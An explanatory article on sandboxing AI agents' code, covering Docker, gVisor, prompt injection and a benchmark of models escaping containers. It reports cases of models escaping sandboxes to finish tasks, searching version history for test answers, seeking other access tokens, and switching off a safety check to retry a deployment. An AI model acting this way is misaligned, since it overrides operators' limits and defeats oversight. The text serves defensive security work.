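# Sandboxed execution of AI-generated code: containers, serverless runtimes, WebAssembly and the problem of multi-step plans

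## Why AI-written code runs in a sandbox, and how agents work in steps

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model with tools. The software around the model runs the commands it writes and returns the results, so the agent can change files, start programs and call outside services. Developers often run those commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact.

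Running code can help a capable model a good deal, even outside programming. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' answers to problems in mathematics, chemistry and other non-programming fields, with and without a basic virtual computer that had a terminal, a file editor and Python. With the computer, GPT-5's mathematics score rose from 87.8 to 97.9, but the score of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 46.0 to 32.5. The sandbox is therefore also where the agent works. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists among the sandbox's components an isolated set of files, installed software, a shell for typed commands, a language runtime and limits on resources.

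Take an ordinary office task. A company wants a sales forecast, and the agent's work comes to five steps:

1. Download a sales file from a supplier's website.
2. Install a library, meaning a package of ready-made forecasting code.
3. Clean the data.
4. Fit a forecast.
5. Upload a report to the company's shared drive.

These steps need different resources. Cleaning and fitting need only files and processor time. The download and the installation need the network, and the installation also runs code that strangers wrote. The upload needs the network and a password or access token. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a Linux sandbox for agents, includes in its threat model the fact that a single task can combine stages that deserve different levels of trust.

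### One turn of the agent loop

The agent loop is the cycle in which the model chooses an action, the surrounding software runs it, and the result goes back to the model. Each action, together with its result, is a step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, for example, Codex assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a tool call, in this case a request to print the file with the command `cat README.md`. Codex runs the command, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. OpenAI calls everything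 from the user's message to that reply one turn, and a single turn may contain hundreds of tool calls.

The sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in shell tool, which starts processes on the local machine. Users can add other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside services, but Bolin notes that those tools have to enforce their own safeguards. If the forecasting agent uploaded its report through an MCP tool, step 5 would take place outside the sandbox.

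Startup speed also matters. *Sandlock* reports that one task may run package installs, tests, downloads and freshly written Python snippets dozens of times a minute. If each command starts a new sandbox, a delay of several seconds is very hard to tolerate, though it would be tolerable once per task.

### Choosing each action, or planning first

Codex picks each action after seeing the result of the last one. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, short for "reason and act". It works well when something unexpected happens. In one of Cheng and colleagues' chemistry problems, the model had to predict molecular properties from the names of compounds. It installed a chemistry library, which failed to load because of a version conflict. By its eighth action it was installing Java instead, and by its eighteenth it was using a different program to turn the names into molecular structures. A plan written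 at the start would probably not have included these steps.

In a plan-then-execute design, the model writes the whole plan before any step runs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) divides the work between a planner, usually a strong model, and an executor that carries out the steps one at a time. The executor can be a smaller model or an ordinary program with no model. The forecasting task suits this design because its five steps are known in advance. The expensive planning model runs once or twice instead of once per action, and a person or a checking program can inspect the plan before any step runs.

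A fixed plan is rigid. If the sales file turns out to be a scanned PDF, the plan for cleaning it is wrong, and the agent must either fail or return to the planner. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore also describe hybrids, in which a fixed plan sets the steps and a small ReAct agent works out how to do each one. Without limits, either kind of agent can use too much time and money. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software around models, reports that production systems cap the number of steps, the running time and the cost of each step.

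### Three ways the code can do harm

The most obvious source of harm is a mistake, where the model misreads an instruction or misjudges how far an action reaches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), about the company's coding agent, describes a user who wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been somebody else's. A similar error can occur in step 2 of the forecasting task, where the model can make up the name of a package and then install whatever exists under that name. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists malware that arrives this way among the risks of coding agents.

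Text in a web page, file or tool result can also mislead the model, which may follow it as if it were an instruction. This is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruiting software that uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV instructing the model to approve it, and the model does. David C compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking which input is data, because a database engine treats data and commands differently. A language model has no such division and predicts what comes next from a single stream of text, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C therefore advises designers to restrict what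 a misled system can do.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, code proposals and comments on the code-hosting site GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. That is rare, but the search could not catch attacks in plainly visible text. More than half of the attacks targeted the agents that a project's own maintainers use. When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

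Attack success rates depend heavily on the model and on how hard the attacker tries. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) recorded an average of 19.6% across the models tested, some of them old and all without added defenses. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts per model in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). None succeeded against three recent Claude models running with Anthropic's automatic check on actions, while 19% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and no such check. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, so the comparison between companies is imperfect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on another benchmark, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 is about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after a hundred attempts that adapt to the model's responses.

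Planning first gives some protection against planted instructions. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) objects to ReAct because outside text enters the prompt immediately before the model picks its next action. Del Rosario and colleagues argue that if the plan is complete before the agent reads anything from outside, a planted instruction cannot add a step or call an unplanned tool. It can still corrupt the data passed between steps. In their example, an agent looks up a company report and emails a summary to the chief executive. The plan runs as written, but the email contains the attacker's text.

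The protection probably weakens as the agent regains flexibility. If the executor is itself a ReAct agent, it reads the sales file before choosing commands, so an instruction planted in the file could steer what it does in that step. A planner that revises the plan after a failure may also read the planted text. Code adds another risk, because even a harmless-sounding step like "clean the data" permits almost any program. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore recommend sandboxed execution in addition to the plan, and limiting tools to those the current step needs.

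The remaining source of harm is a model that pursues its task by means nobody intended. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Better models make fewer errors, but they are also better at finding ways around unwritten restrictions. Everyday cases look like diligence, as when one agent responded to a login error by searching configuration files for other access tokens, and another, whose deployment failed a safety check, retried with the check switched off. Such behavior can be hard to distinguish from a mistake. Anthropic classifies the deletion of remote code branches after a misread instruction as overeager behavior, though it could also be called an error. Anthropic separately lists models with goals of their own, which it had not seen in practice when it published the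 list.

The cause of an agent's harmful behavior makes little difference to the design of a sandbox. Prasakis calls the reason an agent turns hostile "immaterial" and assumes that the agent has full privileges inside the sandbox. An access token that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the danger comes from a typing error, a planted sentence or a clever shortcut.

There is little evidence that having a person approve each action can replace a sandbox. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the requests they see. When Anthropic replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command in coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the testers refused it 13.6% of the time. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands but still let about one in nine through. Even so, many people work without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis of 68 coding-agent users, recruited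 mostly through personal and university networks, fewer than 40% used one.

### The operating system underneath

A process is a running program, so a calculator and a music player open at the same time are separate processes. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, and switches the processor between processes many times a second. To open a file, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. A word processor does this whenever someone saves a letter.

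The host is the machine and operating system on which a sandbox runs, such as the laptop of the analyst who wanted the forecast. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, with its own kernel. Some people use one to run Windows within macOS.

A sandbox's attack surface is all the code and interfaces outside it that the code inside can reach, such as system calls, shared folders and network services. The more of these there are, the more an attacker can try. Egress is network traffic from the sandbox to the outside, such as a file upload.

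The kernel matters because many sandboxes share it with the host. A container, the most familiar kind of sandbox, is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and users, but its system calls go to the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a guide to running agents on server clusters, points out that one flaw in that kernel can be enough to let code escape. It suggests either running a second kernel as an ordinary program to answer the system calls, or giving each workload a lightweight virtual machine.

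Neither remedy solves the problem of outbound network traffic. An agent has to reach package registries and other services, so operators list the permitted addresses. But a permitted service may accept uploads to anyone's account, and Anthropic now treats every function available through a permitted address as part of the attack surface.

### Four questions about any sandbox

Existing coding agents use different kinds of isolation. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of their source code, found one that runs each command in a fresh shell with no container, five that rely on Docker containers, and one, Codex, that uses the operating system's built-in access controls.

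1. What enforces the boundary? Prasakis distinguishes three places for it: the host's own kernel, a language runtime that confines the programs it runs, and a virtual machine with a separate kernel. The answer identifies the code in which a flaw would let the agent out.

2. What remains shared? It may be the kernel, a folder, a network connection or a login. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran inside a full virtual machine, yet a misled agent could still damage the folder that the user had opened to it, as Anthropic acknowledges. If the only copy of the sales file is in that folder, a separate kernel does nothing to save it.

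3. What software can run inside? Forecasting libraries for Python often include compiled machine code and expect an ordinary Linux system. A sandbox that accepts only a restricted kind of program may be safer and still fail at step 2.

4. What survives from one step to the next? The library from step 2 has to be there in step 4, and so does the cleaned table from step 3. Anything harmful that came with them survives too. A malicious package from step 2 is still in the sandbox when the access token for the company's drive arrives in step 5, and the wall around the sandbox does not stand between the two. Wiping the sandbox after each step would remove the package, and the library and the table with it, unless something carries the wanted files across.

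## Docker containers, the usual sandbox for agents

Docker is a program for packaging software and running it in containers, developed by a company of the same name. People used it to ship web applications long before they used it for agents, because a program packaged with its libraries runs the same way on any machine. Much of the open-source agent software relies on ordinary Docker isolation because it is fast and existing programs work in it, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026). In the sales-forecast example, a Python library with compiled parts should install in a container much as it would on an ordinary Linux server.

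Docker describes a container as a "loosely isolated environment", which is a fair description, since its processes run directly on the host's kernel.

### From an image to a running container

The software around an agent can start a container with the command `docker run`. The command goes to the Docker daemon, a background program that manages the containers on a machine. The daemon then works through these steps:

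1. It looks for the image, a read-only template with the files that the container starts from, and downloads it if the machine has no copy.
2. It creates a container from the image.
3. It adds a writable layer of storage on top of the image.
4. It connects the container to a network.
5. It starts the container and runs the requested program inside.

An image is a stack of layers, each of which records only the changes from the layer below. An image for the forecasting agent might have Ubuntu Linux at the bottom, then Python, then a few tools for handling tables. When a program in the container changes one of these files, Docker copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy, a method called copy-on-write. In an example in Docker's *Storage drivers*, five containers start from one image of 7.75 megabytes and take up no further space for their files until they write something.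 The first change to a large file is slow because Docker has to copy the whole file. Newer versions of Docker manage the layers with different software, but images still consist of layers.

Deleting a file in a later layer of an image hides the file but doesn't remove it from the earlier layer. If someone adds a password or access token in one layer and deletes it in the next, anyone who has the image can probably still recover it.

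Whatever the agent installs or saves stays in the container's writable layer from one step to the next, even if the container stops. Deleting the container discards this layer and leaves the image unchanged. Files that have to outlive the container go into a volume, which is storage outside the writable layer, so malware saved there can also survive the deletion.

The Docker daemon relies on other programs to isolate containers. According to Docker's *Alternative container runtimes*, it uses containerd to create, start and stop them, and containerd by default uses runc. The Open Container Initiative's *runc* is a command-line tool that starts containers according to an industry standard. Docker and other companies founded the initiative in 2015 to write such standards. Accenture's *Docker* (2021) describes a small process called a shim that remains as the container's parent. The shim allows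 runc to exit once the container is running and an operator to restart Docker without stopping the containers.

From then on, the kernel enforces the isolation. Because runc works only on Linux, Docker on a Mac first starts a Linux virtual machine, and the containers share that machine's kernel.

### What the kernel restricts

Namespaces limit what the processes in a container can see. Each container gets its own process list, file tree and network interfaces. If the forecasting agent lists the running programs, it sees its Python script but not the analyst's email program. Linux has had the main namespaces since July 2008, so the code is fairly mature.

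By default, a container can reach the internet through the host's connection, even though it has its own network interface. This lets step 5 upload the report to the company's drive, but the same access lets malicious code upload the sales file to somebody else's. Containers on the same host can also contact each other by default. Operators can configure restrictions on both kinds of traffic.

Control groups cap the memory, processor time and disk traffic that a container may use, so that a badly written forecasting script cannot bring down the whole machine. Docker points out that they do not prevent one container from accessing another's data.

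Linux traditionally gives one user, called root, power over everything on the machine. Capabilities split that power into separate permissions, and Docker gives a container only a short list of them. A program running as root inside the container can therefore install packages, but it cannot load new code into the kernel or attach the host's disks. It still has the same user number as root on the host, so it would run as root there if it escaped the container. Docker can map the container's root to an ordinary user on the host, but this feature is off by default.

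The last of the main restrictions is seccomp, a filter on system calls named after the kernel feature behind it. Docker's default filter lists the permitted calls, and the kernel returns an error for any other call. This blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls. Docker says it blocks several of them because they affect things that namespaces do not cover. For example, all containers share the system clock, so a container that could set the time would set it for the whole machine. The kernel's store of cryptographic keys has the same problem. Docker blocks other calls because of their history, including one that caused an old container breakout and three that belong to an input/output system with a record of security flaws.

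Many of the blocked system calls also need a capability that Docker has already removed, so a mistake in one restriction does not necessarily let them through. On some Linux systems, AppArmor or SELinux enforces further access rules. But the filter still allows more than 250 system calls. Docker describes it as only "moderately protective", though a stricter filter would break more programs.

All of these restrictions are features of the kernel, which every container on the machine shares. O'Reilly's *Docker security* calls this shared kernel a single point of failure. A virtual machine also has a weak point, in the software that imitates the hardware.

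### Containers configured too loosely

Containers fail in two ways. One is misconfiguration, where the software works as designed but the operator has given the container too much access. The other is a flaw in the runtime or the kernel, a programming error that can affect even a correctly configured container. An operator can correct a misconfiguration as soon as someone notices it, but a flaw remains until somebody writes a patch and the operator installs it.

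Docker's flexibility makes containers easy to misconfigure. An operator can share any folder on the host with a container, including the root folder that holds everything else, and Docker does not limit what the container may do there. Docker also has a "privileged" mode, which removes most of the restrictions described above. The Docker daemon normally runs as root and creates containers with whatever settings it receives, so Docker advises that only trusted users should control it. An agent that builds and tests containers needs a daemon. The quick solution is to connect the agent to the host's daemon, but the agent's own container then offers little protection.

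It is hard to say how common such mistakes are. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges. "Elevated privileges" might only mean that programs ran as root inside the container, so the figure does not show how many containers are easy to escape.

SandboxEval is a set of tests for finding loose settings before untrusted code does. The researchers, who work at the UL Research Institutes, wrote 51 small Python programs, each of which checks for something that harmful code might try:

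- Nineteen look for information about the system, its folders and its files.
- Seventeen concern changes to files, such as moving or deleting them, or changing who owns them.
- Eight try to contact the outside world, for example by web request, email or cloud storage.
- Seven cover dangerous operations, such as filling the disk, gaining root access or shutting the machine down.

When a real attempt could have done damage, the researchers used a harmless substitute. For instance, they checked whether a program had permission to overwrite a file instead of overwriting it.

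In tests on Dyff, an AI evaluation platform that runs other people's code, all the attempts at outside contact and all the dangerous operations failed. On a research laptop without a sandbox, every attempt at outside contact succeeded, and so did the shutdown. The Dyff container also exposed environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts, and some of them held keys and network addresses. The team reviewed whether the container needed these variables.

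The good results on Dyff do not carry over to an ordinary Docker container, because Dyff runs the code as a user without root privileges, blocks almost all network traffic and uses gVisor, a second kernel between the code and the host. SandboxEval checks only whether certain actions are possible, so it would miss an unknown error in the kernel. Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that the 51 tests do not cover every kind of malicious activity.

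Whether a result is good or bad also depends on the step. Step 1 of the forecasting task requires a successful web request, but in step 3 such a request is an unnecessary risk. A single container with fixed settings for the whole task has to allow everything that any of the five steps needs. Similarly, if the operator passes in the access token for the company's drive as an environment variable when the container starts, the token is already there when the agent installs a stranger's package in step 2.

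### Flaws in the runtime and the kernel

Sarai (2024) announced CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runc that leaked an internal file descriptor (a handle for an open file) and allowed full breakouts from containers. The Open Container Initiative patched it in early 2024.

A flaw in the kernel is harder to deal with, because Docker does not maintain the kernel. In April 2026 researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the part of Linux that offers cryptographic functions to ordinary programs. It allowed a program without special privileges to alter the copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory. A container did not confine the damage because the kernel keeps one set of these copies for the whole machine, so the host and other containers could read the altered files too (Docker, 2026). These included files in the image layers that containers share to save space.

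The flaw affected kernels going back to about 2017, and Docker's default settings did not block it. Attack code became public before many Linux distributions had a patch. Docker therefore tightened its system-call filter, but the first attempt cut off network access for many older 32-bit programs. The next version, 29.4.3, restored their access and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, which can make finer distinctions than the filter. Docker describes these changes as mitigation and a kernel update as the real fix. Ubuntu did not yet have that update when Docker published its account on May 27, four weeks after the disclosure.

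For a time, then, someone could run containers with the recommended settings, install every available update and still be exposed. Proper configuration does not guarantee that containers are safe.

The default settings have a better record than this one case suggests. Docker lists past kernel bugs that they blocked, many of them in functions that a container cannot reach unless the operator adds privileges. The list includes only bugs that the defaults stopped, and Copy Fail shows that others get through, so Docker seems too optimistic when it infers that the defaults probably stop unknown bugs just as well as known ones. But the list does show how the two kinds of failure combine, because an operator who runs a container in privileged mode also gives up the protection against kernel bugs, including those nobody has found yet.

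### How often models escape: SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well AI models can break out of containers. They put each container inside a virtual machine and placed a file with a secret text outside the container but inside the virtual machine. A model that submits the text has escaped the container, but the virtual machine still prevents it from reaching the researchers' own systems.

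The researchers planted a known weakness in each of the public benchmark's 18 tasks. Four tasks concern orchestration software, which manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the container runtime and its settings, and six concern the kernel. A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need, and two other experts checked the ratings. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 should take a professional less than half an hour.

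Each model made five attempts at each task. It had a command line inside the container, usually with root privileges there. The instructions told it to escape but did not name the weakness. In the first round, an attempt ended after 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. These were some of the overall results:

| Model | Attempts that escaped | 95% confidence interval |
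|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9–24% |

Success fell steeply with difficulty, which the averages don't show. The large models did well on levels 1 and 2, which mostly involve misconfigurations. On level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of attempts. No model escaped on level 4 or 5. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, and success rose with the number of tokens, so an attacker who fails once can afford to try again or let the model work for longer.

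Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5. The researchers suspect that a change in training weakened its skills as an agent, but say they cannot tell. The transcripts suggest that its score may also partly reflect how willing it was to attempt an escape. GPT-5.2 stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts, and about 46% of its attempts contained language that looked like a refusal. Anyone who uses that score to judge a container may therefore be relying partly on the model's reluctance, which a prompt injection might be able to remove.

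About two months after the benchmark's release, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in each of the 18 public tasks, including those on levels 4 and 5. The researchers had to update the paper with this result.

"At least once" is a generous measure, though, because Mythos Preview also had 14 failed attempts. If it made the full 90 attempts, five for each task, it escaped in about 84% of them. The same calculation gives roughly two thirds for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. These newer models could also use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier limit, so some of the improvement probably comes from the higher limit. But the score may understate what Mythos Preview can do, because in all 14 failures it had crashed the sandbox. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in a real deployment it would attract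 attention and end the agent's work. The owner of the forecast could also lose the cleaned table.

Every rate in the benchmark is for escape from a container with a known weakness, not from a correctly configured, fully patched one. The researchers deliberately left out undiscovered flaws so that they could compare models on a fixed set of known ones. They also explicitly told the models to escape and did not monitor them for suspicious behavior, so the rates do not show how often an agent would try to escape during ordinary work, or how often a well-defended company would fail to stop it. A perfect score means that a model can find and exploit each of the 18 weaknesses at least some of the time, which is still serious for anyone who has not checked their containers recently.

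The researchers also made some configuration mistakes. While they were developing the tasks, models found four unintended ways to escape, two of which relied on unchanged default settings in the virtual machine. The researchers fixed these and read through successful attempts to look for others. If specialists in container escapes overlook a default setting, a developer setting up an agent in an afternoon probably will too.

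Marchand and colleagues recommend treating "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default. Their data support this for containers with old software or careless settings. For well-maintained containers, cases like Copy Fail are better evidence, because the settings were right and no patch existed yet. The paper also summarizes similar advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which considers a virtual machine the bare minimum for strong isolation, with a container inside it to remove network access and other privileges the code does not need.

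## gVisor, a second kernel between the code and the host

gVisor lets an operator keep using containers without giving the code inside them direct use of the host's kernel. It is a program that does a kernel's job for one sandbox while running on the host as an ordinary process. Google released it as open-source software in 2018. In October 2026 its developers announced that the project was moving to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation, according to gVisor's *Blog*.

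gVisor comes with runsc, a replacement for runc, so Docker can start the same images as before with a different runtime underneath. The largest part of gVisor is the Sentry, which reimplements Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems and network stack from scratch. gVisor's introduction for security researchers points out that the Sentry is in Go, a programming language that rules out many of the memory errors behind kernel flaws. A separate process, the Gofer, controls which of the host's files a container can use.

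### How a program opens a file

In step 3 of the forecasting task, a Python script opens the sales file. In an ordinary container that request goes straight to the host's kernel. Under gVisor it takes a longer route:

1. The script makes the system call. A filter in the host's kernel stops the call before it takes effect and sends the script's process a signal.
2. A small piece of gVisor code inside that process catches the signal and writes the request into memory that it shares with the Sentry.
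3. The Sentry looks up the path in its own file system. Some files exist only there, such as the process list under `/proc`, and the Sentry can open those by itself.
4. The sales file is on the host's disk, so the Sentry makes a system call of its own to open it. It starts from a handle for the container's folder, which the Gofer has supplied.
5. The Sentry returns the result to the script. When the script later reads the file, the Sentry reads it from the host and passes on the data.

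Systrap, described in *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023), is now gVisor's default method of intercepting system calls. On x86 processors, it can replace the instruction behind a system call with a jump to gVisor's own code, so that later calls from the same place avoid a slow signal. An alternative method uses the processor's virtualization features. According to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, this method runs best on physical servers, while Systrap is often faster inside a virtual machine.

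The Sentry handles many requests without calling the host. If the script requests its own process ID, for instance, the Sentry looks it up in a table of the sandbox's processes.

Step 4 used to be slower and stricter. Until 2023 the Gofer opened every file on the Sentry's behalf, and the Sentry had no permission to open anything. According to Ranjan (2023), in *Faster filesystem access with Directfs*, the developers changed the default because sending a message to another process for every file operation took too much time. The Sentry now opens files directly, but only inside the folders for which it has a handle, and it cannot follow symbolic links (files that point to other files) out of them. As a result, gVisor relies less on its system-call filter and more on Linux's own file isolation. Ranjan says that this does not compromise security, but gVisor's *Filesystem* states that switching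 Directfs off increases security and reduces speed.

### What an attacker can still reach

An attacker usually has to make particular system calls with carefully chosen arguments to exploit a kernel flaw. Code inside gVisor cannot do this to the host's kernel directly, because the Sentry determines the host calls and their arguments. If the code takes over the Sentry through a bug, a filter still restricts the system calls the Sentry can make. An escape therefore normally requires one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel. The two kernels share no code, so the same mistake is unlikely to be in both.

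In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five sandbox products on one server in May 2026. The Sentry's filter allowed 84 system calls, while Docker's default filter allows more than 250. In 2019 the Sentry's filter allowed 55, according to *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). Direct file access probably explains part of the increase, since it needs calls that the older filter blocked.

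The number of different calls matters more here than how often the Sentry makes them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did 100 runs of a short Python program that loaded pandas and NumPy, two libraries a forecasting script might well use. The Sentry made about 1.3 million host calls, but of only 41 kinds.

They also checked 14 kernel features that past attacks had relied on. Five were reachable under gVisor and 11 under Daytona, a product built on runc. The comparison somewhat overstates gVisor's advantage, because Daytona starts its containers in privileged mode, and a reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable. But some of the difference comes from gVisor's design. For example, Docker relies on its filter to block `io_uring`, the flaw-prone input/output system, whereas the Sentry does not implement it.

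gVisor's public record is good so far. In the two years to May 20, 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found three published flaws in it. Two leaked information about the host and one let code gain privileges inside the sandbox. None allowed an escape, whereas all four runc flaws in the same period did. The only gVisor escape they found on record dates from 2018 and came from a gap in the system-call filter, which allowed code to rename files on the host. They also judge that Copy Fail, the kernel flaw that got past Docker's default settings in April 2026, largely does not affect code inside gVisor. A short list of flaws can mean that few people have looked for them, but gVisor's developers continuously test the Sentry with automatically generated input, which makes that explanation less likely.

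Operators still have to trust several components outside the Sentry. gVisor's *Security Model* relies on the host's kernel and hardware to defend against processor flaws such as Spectre, which let one program infer another's data. The host's control groups have to stop a script from using up the machine's resources. Operators also have to trust the software that starts containers, since a flaw there could cause a container to start without gVisor. If the sandbox has access to a graphics processor, gVisor relays commands to the host's driver, so sandboxed code could again exploit a flaw in that driver.

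Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that runsc discards any AppArmor profile without a warning, so an operator who sets one for extra protection may wrongly believe that it applies. They also found two small leaks that let code in the sandbox read how much memory the host has in total and the machine's model name, which on a cloud server can reveal the provider.

A second kernel also does nothing to stop a malicious library from using an access token in the same sandbox.

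### Slower calls and missing features

gVisor does not slow down calculations, because they run directly on the processor. It slows down system calls, so the delay depends on how many a program makes. Among Bogomolov's benchmarks, video encoding makes few calls, training a machine-learning model makes more, and compiling software makes a great many. gVisor should therefore add little time to fitting the forecast in step 4. It should add more to installing the library in step 2, because that can involve thousands of small files.

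gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates the costs that follow from the design from those that better code could remove. Every system call has to pass through an additional layer, and no amount of programming will change that. The network stack and file system, however, are younger than Linux's and less efficient, and both have improved.

In 2019, Young and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published the most detailed of the early measurements. They found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and that large downloads were 2.8 times slower. Importing common Python libraries from a folder on the host usually took two to four times as long. Opening and closing a file through the Gofer slowed the most, taking 518 microseconds instead of 2.4, or 216 times as long. The same operation took 28 microseconds when the file was in the Sentry's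 own memory.

The developers went on to address the problems these figures show, so the figures are a poor guide to gVisor today. File access was slow partly because the Sentry sent the Gofer a separate message for each part of a path, as Google Cloud explains, so opening a file four folders deep took several messages. The developers removed most of these messages. In 2023 they also began to keep changes to the container's main file system in a layer that the Sentry manages itself, which gVisor's *Rootfs Overlay* (2023) recommends for programs that use many files. Ranjan reports that direct file access more than doubled the speed of a test that repeatedly looked up a file's details, and cut the running time of more realistic workloads by 12%.

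*Caging the Agents* (2026) gives more recent figures from a healthcare deployment of agents on gVisor. It puts the added delay at roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection, and the overhead on sequential file reads at 20–40%. The model in that deployment took between half a second and three seconds to respond, so users of an agent that mostly waits for a model would hardly notice the overhead. But a coding agent that compiles a large project after every change spends much more of its time on files, and *Sandlock*, which presents a competing design, mentions build tools as a weak point of gVisor.

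Incompatibility can be harder to deal with than slowness. A program can use a kernel feature only if the Sentry implements it. gVisor's developers deliberately leave out some specialized features to keep the attack surface small, and have not yet added others. A missing feature may produce a clear error message, or it may cause the program to run rarely tested code. The developers are closing these gaps, and since September 2026 gVisor has been able to run systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, and even a full desktop.

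### Tencent's 74,379 comparisons

The best public evidence on compatibility comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which uses gVisor to train AI agents (Tan, Liu and Chen, *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, April 2026). The agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever scored well. For a programming task, each attempt needs a place to install software, change code, run the tests and try again. Tencent starts millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for this purpose.

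The company chose gVisor partly for cost. It works with existing Docker and Kubernetes systems and runs inside the ordinary virtual machines that cloud providers rent out. MicroVMs can also run inside virtual machines, but only some clouds allow this, and it is often slow. Tan and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that microVMs have to run on physical servers.

Compatibility matters a great deal in training. If a correct program fails its tests because of a quirk in the sandbox, the model gets a bad score for good work. The engineers therefore ran the same tests under runc and under gVisor and looked for differences. They used 74,379 cases from ten datasets, most of them built from real software projects. With over a dozen programming languages in their training data and many different build tools, they could not investigate every discrepancy by hand, so they gave much of the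 work to AI coding agents:

1. The system ran each case under both runtimes and saved the logs.
2. It filtered out random noise and kept the cases that failed only under gVisor.
3. A model read the logs and the relevant source code, and wrote a report on the probable cause.
4. The system sorted the reports by what needed fixing, which could be gVisor, the test, the environment or a timing problem in the software under test.

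Models analyzed thousands of cases this way. The engineers then reviewed more than 100 representative cases in depth, and people continued to check proposed fixes. Tan and colleagues do not report how often the models' diagnoses were wrong.

One of the real bugs affected tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, which ran in each agent's container. Under gVisor, tmux used 96.6% of a processor core while idle. When tmux made a system call to wait for activity on files and connections, gVisor overwrote part of the request, which Linux never does, and tmux went into an endless loop. After the fix, its processor use fell to zero. Tests for the file-synchronization program Syncthing failed for two unrelated reasons. gVisor lacked a system call for copying data between files, and it did not notify programs when another program emptied a file.

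Other failures seen under gVisor had causes outside it. A build of the Thunderbird email app for Android often failed because one command was deleting a folder while another was still writing to it. gVisor's slower system calls made the collision more likely, but the build also failed in five of seven runs under runc. Running the two commands one after the other fixed this. A test for the website generator Jekyll failed about a third of the time in any environment, depending on the random order in which the tests ran.

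These were some of the pass rates before and after the fixes:

| Dataset | Cases | runc | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| All ten datasets | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

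Tan and colleagues conclude that replacing runc with gVisor causes almost no loss of correctness, which seems fair for their own workload. But the overall pass rates are nearly equal partly because differences in opposite directions cancel out. gVisor still passed about 65 fewer cases than runc on Multi-SWE-RL, and about 49 more on Multi-SWE-bench. Unreliable tests are a more likely explanation for the extra passes than a substitute for Linux running Linux software better than Linux does. The engineers also measured the final rates on the same cases they had used to find the bugs, so a company with different software should expect a few new bugs.

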